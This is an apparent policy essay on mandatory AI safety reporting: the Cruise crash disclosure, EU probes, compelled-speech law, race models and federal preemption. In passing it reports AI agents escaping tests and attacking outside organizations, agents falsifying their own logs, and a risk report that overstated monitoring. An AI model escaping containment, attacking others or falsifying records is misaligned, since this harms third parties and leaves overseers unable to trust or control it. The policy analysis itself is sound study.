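On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

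Cruise staff met regulators the next day but didn't mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. They planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it. Cruise later hired a law firm, which concluded that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and that the staff had failed to point out what it showed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency. On October 24, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

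Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in total, a small sum for the company: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge over a false report. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors also had commercial reasons for stopping, so the suspension can't account for the whole loss.

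Regulators investigating Cruise had two advantages that they mostly lack with AI developers. They knew the car had cameras, so they could demand the footage. The crash also happened on a public street, where the injured woman and the rescuers could contradict an incomplete account. The closest AI equivalent to that footage is the log of what an agent did. But outsiders may not know that an incident occurred, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records. A useful log would have to be stored where neither the agents nor the team running them could alter it.

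The other advantage was that the permit could be withdrawn. California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent to withdraw when a frontier developer files a misleading safety report. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it taken off the market. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a lie in a report wouldn't meet that test on its own. Newsom's recommendations would likewise let California order a shutdown only in an emergency.

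### Europe's first investigations

The European Commission may be the first authority to test how well its enforcement powers work. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. In October the Commission had asked both companies for information, including whether the attacks had affected any organizations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies.

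The companies have a plausible defense, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already questioning whether the Act applied when the inquiry became public in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks stronger for a model the company already sells than for a prototype it never meant to release. If the Commission loses, it won't be able to fine companies for incidents like these, whatever the maximum fine.

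It may also have to deal with incidents that companies didn't report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two others that came to light in 2026: a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software for the Ruby programming language, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about the second. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. Both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, so they don't show how companies behave when failing to report could lead to a fine.

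California Attorney General Rob Bonta says his office is monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News. His lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so SB 53's penalties remain untested.

### Can the government compel these reports?

American companies can challenge a reporting law under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as the ingredients in a food, but much stricter about laws that make it express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject.

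The social media company X won an important case of this kind, *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law, AB 587, required large platforms to tell the state whether and how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their views on controversial kinds of speech. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

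An AI developer would find it harder to make this argument against a duty to report a run's compute, its dates or the score on a specified test, because those are facts about a product. The argument would be stronger against a duty to explain why a model is acceptably safe, since experts disagree about what that means. SB 53 is somewhere in between because it requires developers to describe what they do about catastrophic risk. That is a fact about the company, but AB 587 also required platforms to describe their own policies.

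In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. The company argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on, partly because xAI had not identified specific secrets it would have to reveal. Developers may also get help from the federal government, because a Justice Department task force has made California's AI laws one of its targets, according to Moses.

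AB 2013 was relatively easy to defend because companies can comply by making general statements. Readers would learn much more if a law required companies to name particular datasets, but a company like xAI could then argue more convincingly that it was losing a trade secret.

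## Could mandatory disclosure increase risk?

Mandatory disclosure could increase risk by speeding up a race between developers, giving secrets to rivals or attackers, reassuring people who ought to be worried, or taking the place of a stronger law. The danger depends largely on what the law reveals and to whom, and on whether it stops other governments from going further.

### When racing teams can see each other

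*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

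A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team does, where e stands for "enmity," or how much a team minds losing. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level at least d below the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most s − d, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore stays out only if:

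(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e

The leader can't raise its safety level above d/e, where d is its lead, without risking losing the race. If its lead is 0.2 and e is 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.6 would cut that chance to 40 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be a little more careful, because they will probably win anyway. Only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. For two teams with capabilities of up to 2 and e at 1, the formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 33 percent when they are private. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, the chance is zero.

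The result can reverse when teams mind losing less and risk-taking matters more than skill. With e at 0.5 and capabilities capped at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that the danger comes from close races between bitter rivals.

### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states:

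probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 60 percent of the time if m is 2, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

Learning about a rival now leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, a small lead guarantees so little that even evenly matched states have less reason to cut corners.

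It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness, m, rises as researchers become surer of the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the US could forecast its progress well and had begun spending heavily. Scaling laws make AI progress more predictable too. The leading developers have overtaken each other several times, which suggests that small leads haven't been decisive so far, but that could change if AI starts doing much of the research.

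Both disclosure and secrecy have sped up past races. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy made the missile race worse. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force expected hundreds of them by 1959. By 1961 the Soviets had four missiles, while the US had 40.

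Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile race does suggest that a boast nobody can check may be more dangerous than an accurate report.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about racing. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Disclosure might therefore lead a developer to take more risks if it learns it is behind, or fewer if it sees its rivals being careful.

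Theoretical results differ on how a laggard behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model implies that a wide gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

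### Revealing safety instead of capability

These race models deal with disclosure of capability, whereas most AI reporting laws deal mainly with safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model in which careless teams move faster but may lose their whole market if someone exposes their carelessness.

In an example with invented numbers, two teams share a market worth $100 million, and precautions cost each team $5 million. If both are careful, each earns $45 million. If one is careless and works three times as fast as the other, it earns $75 million, or nothing if it is found out. Carelessness is more profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. The example leaves out losses from a disaster, which are another reason to be careful. A report that makes exposure more likely would slow this race, provided that customers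 do leave a team exposed as careless.

Developers may also need to see each other's capabilities to agree on a slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, rejecting the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

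Even on that view, disclosure can help if the race lasts long enough. Suppose a developer gains 3 points a month when both sides go slowly, 1 when both race, and 4 when it races while the other goes slowly. Keeping a two-year agreement earns 72 points. If the developer breaks it at the start and the other side finds out after t months and starts racing too, the cheater earns:

4t + (24 − t) = 24 + 3t

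This exceeds 72 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than 16 months. If quarterly reports expose it after three months, the cheater earns only 33. Real developers could also cheat near the end of an agreement, when little time is left to punish them, so the agreement would have to be renewable.

The state laws do little to help or harm a slowdown, because the required reports contain little that would lead rivals to race faster or confirm to them that everyone is slowing down. A regulator could do better by collecting each developer's figures in confidence and announcing only whether everyone had kept to the agreed limit. It would also need figures from developers abroad, which may be hard to get.

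### What rivals and attackers could learn

A sudden stop in publication can itself reveal information. American, German and Soviet physicists published their discoveries about nuclear fission in open journals until around 1940, when American scientists began to withhold theirs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

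A rival AI developer would most like to know which training methods work, though sometimes even knowing that something is possible helps. An attacker would want to know where the weights are stored, what the monitoring misses, and which requests get past the model's safeguards. A developer can leave most of this out of its report and still describe how it tested the model and what went wrong.

Regulators can protect companies by combining their reports, as California will do from 2027 in its yearly summary of incidents. This hides little when there are so few developers. If a regulator publishes total training compute for two companies, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Readers would recognize a famous incident even if the company weren't named. For lesser-known incidents, combining the reports would prevent employees, customers and attorneys general from telling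 which company was responsible.

Delaying disclosure can also reduce the risk. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and AI developers could similarly wait to describe a weak safeguard until they have repaired it. Training secrets also lose value as methods improve, though a company two years behind the leaders might still want secrets that are a year old. Delay could also have worked for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November study. If Anthropic had promised to publish it in a year, it would have come too late to influence current decisions, but outsiders could eventually have checked METR's conclusions.

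Confidential filing gives officials the information sooner, but it also creates another place to steal it from. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, stole companies' unpublished results and, according to the SEC, made at least $4.1 million by trading on them. In January 2024 an intruder got into a federal system where chemical plants had filed their security plans, although officials found no evidence that the intruder copied any data.

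An office that held every developer's security plans and training methods would be a very tempting target for thieves. It shouldn't collect model weights or complete training recipes unless it has a specific use for them. Inspectors can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as METR's staff have done, so there isn't a second copy to steal.

These protections also shield companies from criticism. The FRONTIER bill would let developers remove trade secrets and details of their risk-prevention mechanisms from public reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The details about risk prevention are what outsiders most need to judge whether the mechanisms work. But the reports that states now require contain little technical detail, and a rival can probably learn more by hiring one of the developer's engineers, so leakage is not a good reason to abolish them.

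### Advisers who disclosed a conflict gave worse advice

Disclosure can also make people behave less honestly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who got a better look, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In some cases, the guesser knew about this conflict of interest.

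Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Advisers who disclosed a conflict may have felt free to exaggerate after giving fair warning, and they had reason to expect the guessers to discount their advice.

The guessers discounted the advice by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and about $6 when it was disclosed. The larger discount was not enough to offset the advice, which was $4 higher with disclosure, and their guesses rose from about $17 to $18. Disclosure left the advisers with more money and the guessers with less.

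This applies only partly to AI companies. The students were advising strangers and had no reputation to protect, whereas a developer publishes under its own name and may face lawsuits. The students also couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down a conflict, and those who would have had to disclose it tended to avoid it. This later experiment is the better guide to how disclosure would affect an embarrassing practice, which a developer can give up, unlike its interest in selling a model.

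The original result seems most relevant to outside evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a company for fees or access should disclose this, but readers won't know how much to discount its verdict.

### A framework can look like oversight

Governor Newsom warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

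Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 has held up fairly well, given Anthropic's efficient models. But it applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he later signed, because that law also relies on a compute threshold and requires much less of developers. A politician can cite a published safety framework as proof of oversight even if no official has checked whether the company follows it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety frameworks make the public or lawmakers more complacent. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests frameworks could, because the public version of the company's risk report made its monitoring look better than the confidential version did. A framework can also make readers more suspicious, as OpenAI's made the Midas Project.

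A disclaimer would be an easy partial remedy. A US prospectus must state that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor judged whether the document is accurate, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. AI safety frameworks could carry a similar notice until an agency has checked them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required much more than reports. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)).

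Lawmakers weakened SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it. An early version created a new department to enforce the rules, but lawmakers later replaced it with a board within an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that it dealt with harms people were already trying to cause, such as shutting down the electric grid.

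Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The industry had lobbied to weaken SB 53 too, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the result as trading away safety and liability provisions. But SB 1047 had already failed, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

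New York is a clearer case of disclosure rules displacing a stronger law. Its legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and copied most of the reporting duties in California's SB 53. Without SB 53, the governor might still have weakened the bill, but she would have needed other text to replace it with.

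### Washington against the states

President Trump tried to remove state AI laws more directly with his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, including any that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

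The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the same week that the agency would start considering one (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). A weak federal standard could then remove stronger state rules without a vote in Congress. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea that the FCC could override state AI laws (California Attorney General's office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

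So far the order seems to have had little effect on frontier reporting. The task force can't cancel a state law without a court ruling (JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*). In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order singled out (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). That case is about equal protection and wouldn't settle whether states can require safety reports. New York and Illinois adopted their final reporting laws after the order.

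Congress has much more power to displace state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would override AB 2013, California's law on training data, partly because that law also covers small companies. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. LawAI wanted a narrower override of state laws and stronger federal powers.

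The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it targeted. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, defended a uniform standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That concern is reasonable, although the three state laws are so similar that the patchwork is not yet very complicated.

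The July bill would have replaced state rules, but it required more checking than any of the three states do and gave the federal government emergency powers that they lack. The greater danger was that the rules would become hard to tighten. The bill let federal officials raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and a state that tried to cover more efficient models below the threshold might have been breaking federal law. Trahan's November revisions would instead keep stricter state rules and make the federal duties a minimum.

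According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Those powers might make up for the loss of state reporting laws if the government used them.

### Does disclosure lead to stronger rules?

Cigarette labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could kill. In 1965 Congress required only a milder label on packs, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Congress also barred states from requiring other health statements on packs and, until 1969, barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. Tobacco companies later used the labels as a defense in court. Congress passed a ban on television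 and radio advertising of cigarettes in 1970, so the label delayed stronger rules but did not prevent them.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a better precedent. Its first national figures showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and this helped persuade Congress to tighten the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990.

California is also moving from reports toward stronger rules. Newsom recommended independent safety testing less than 14 months after he signed SB 53. But the main reason was the Hugging Face attack, so the law's reports contributed little. If Congress had passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, California probably could not have made that testing compulsory.
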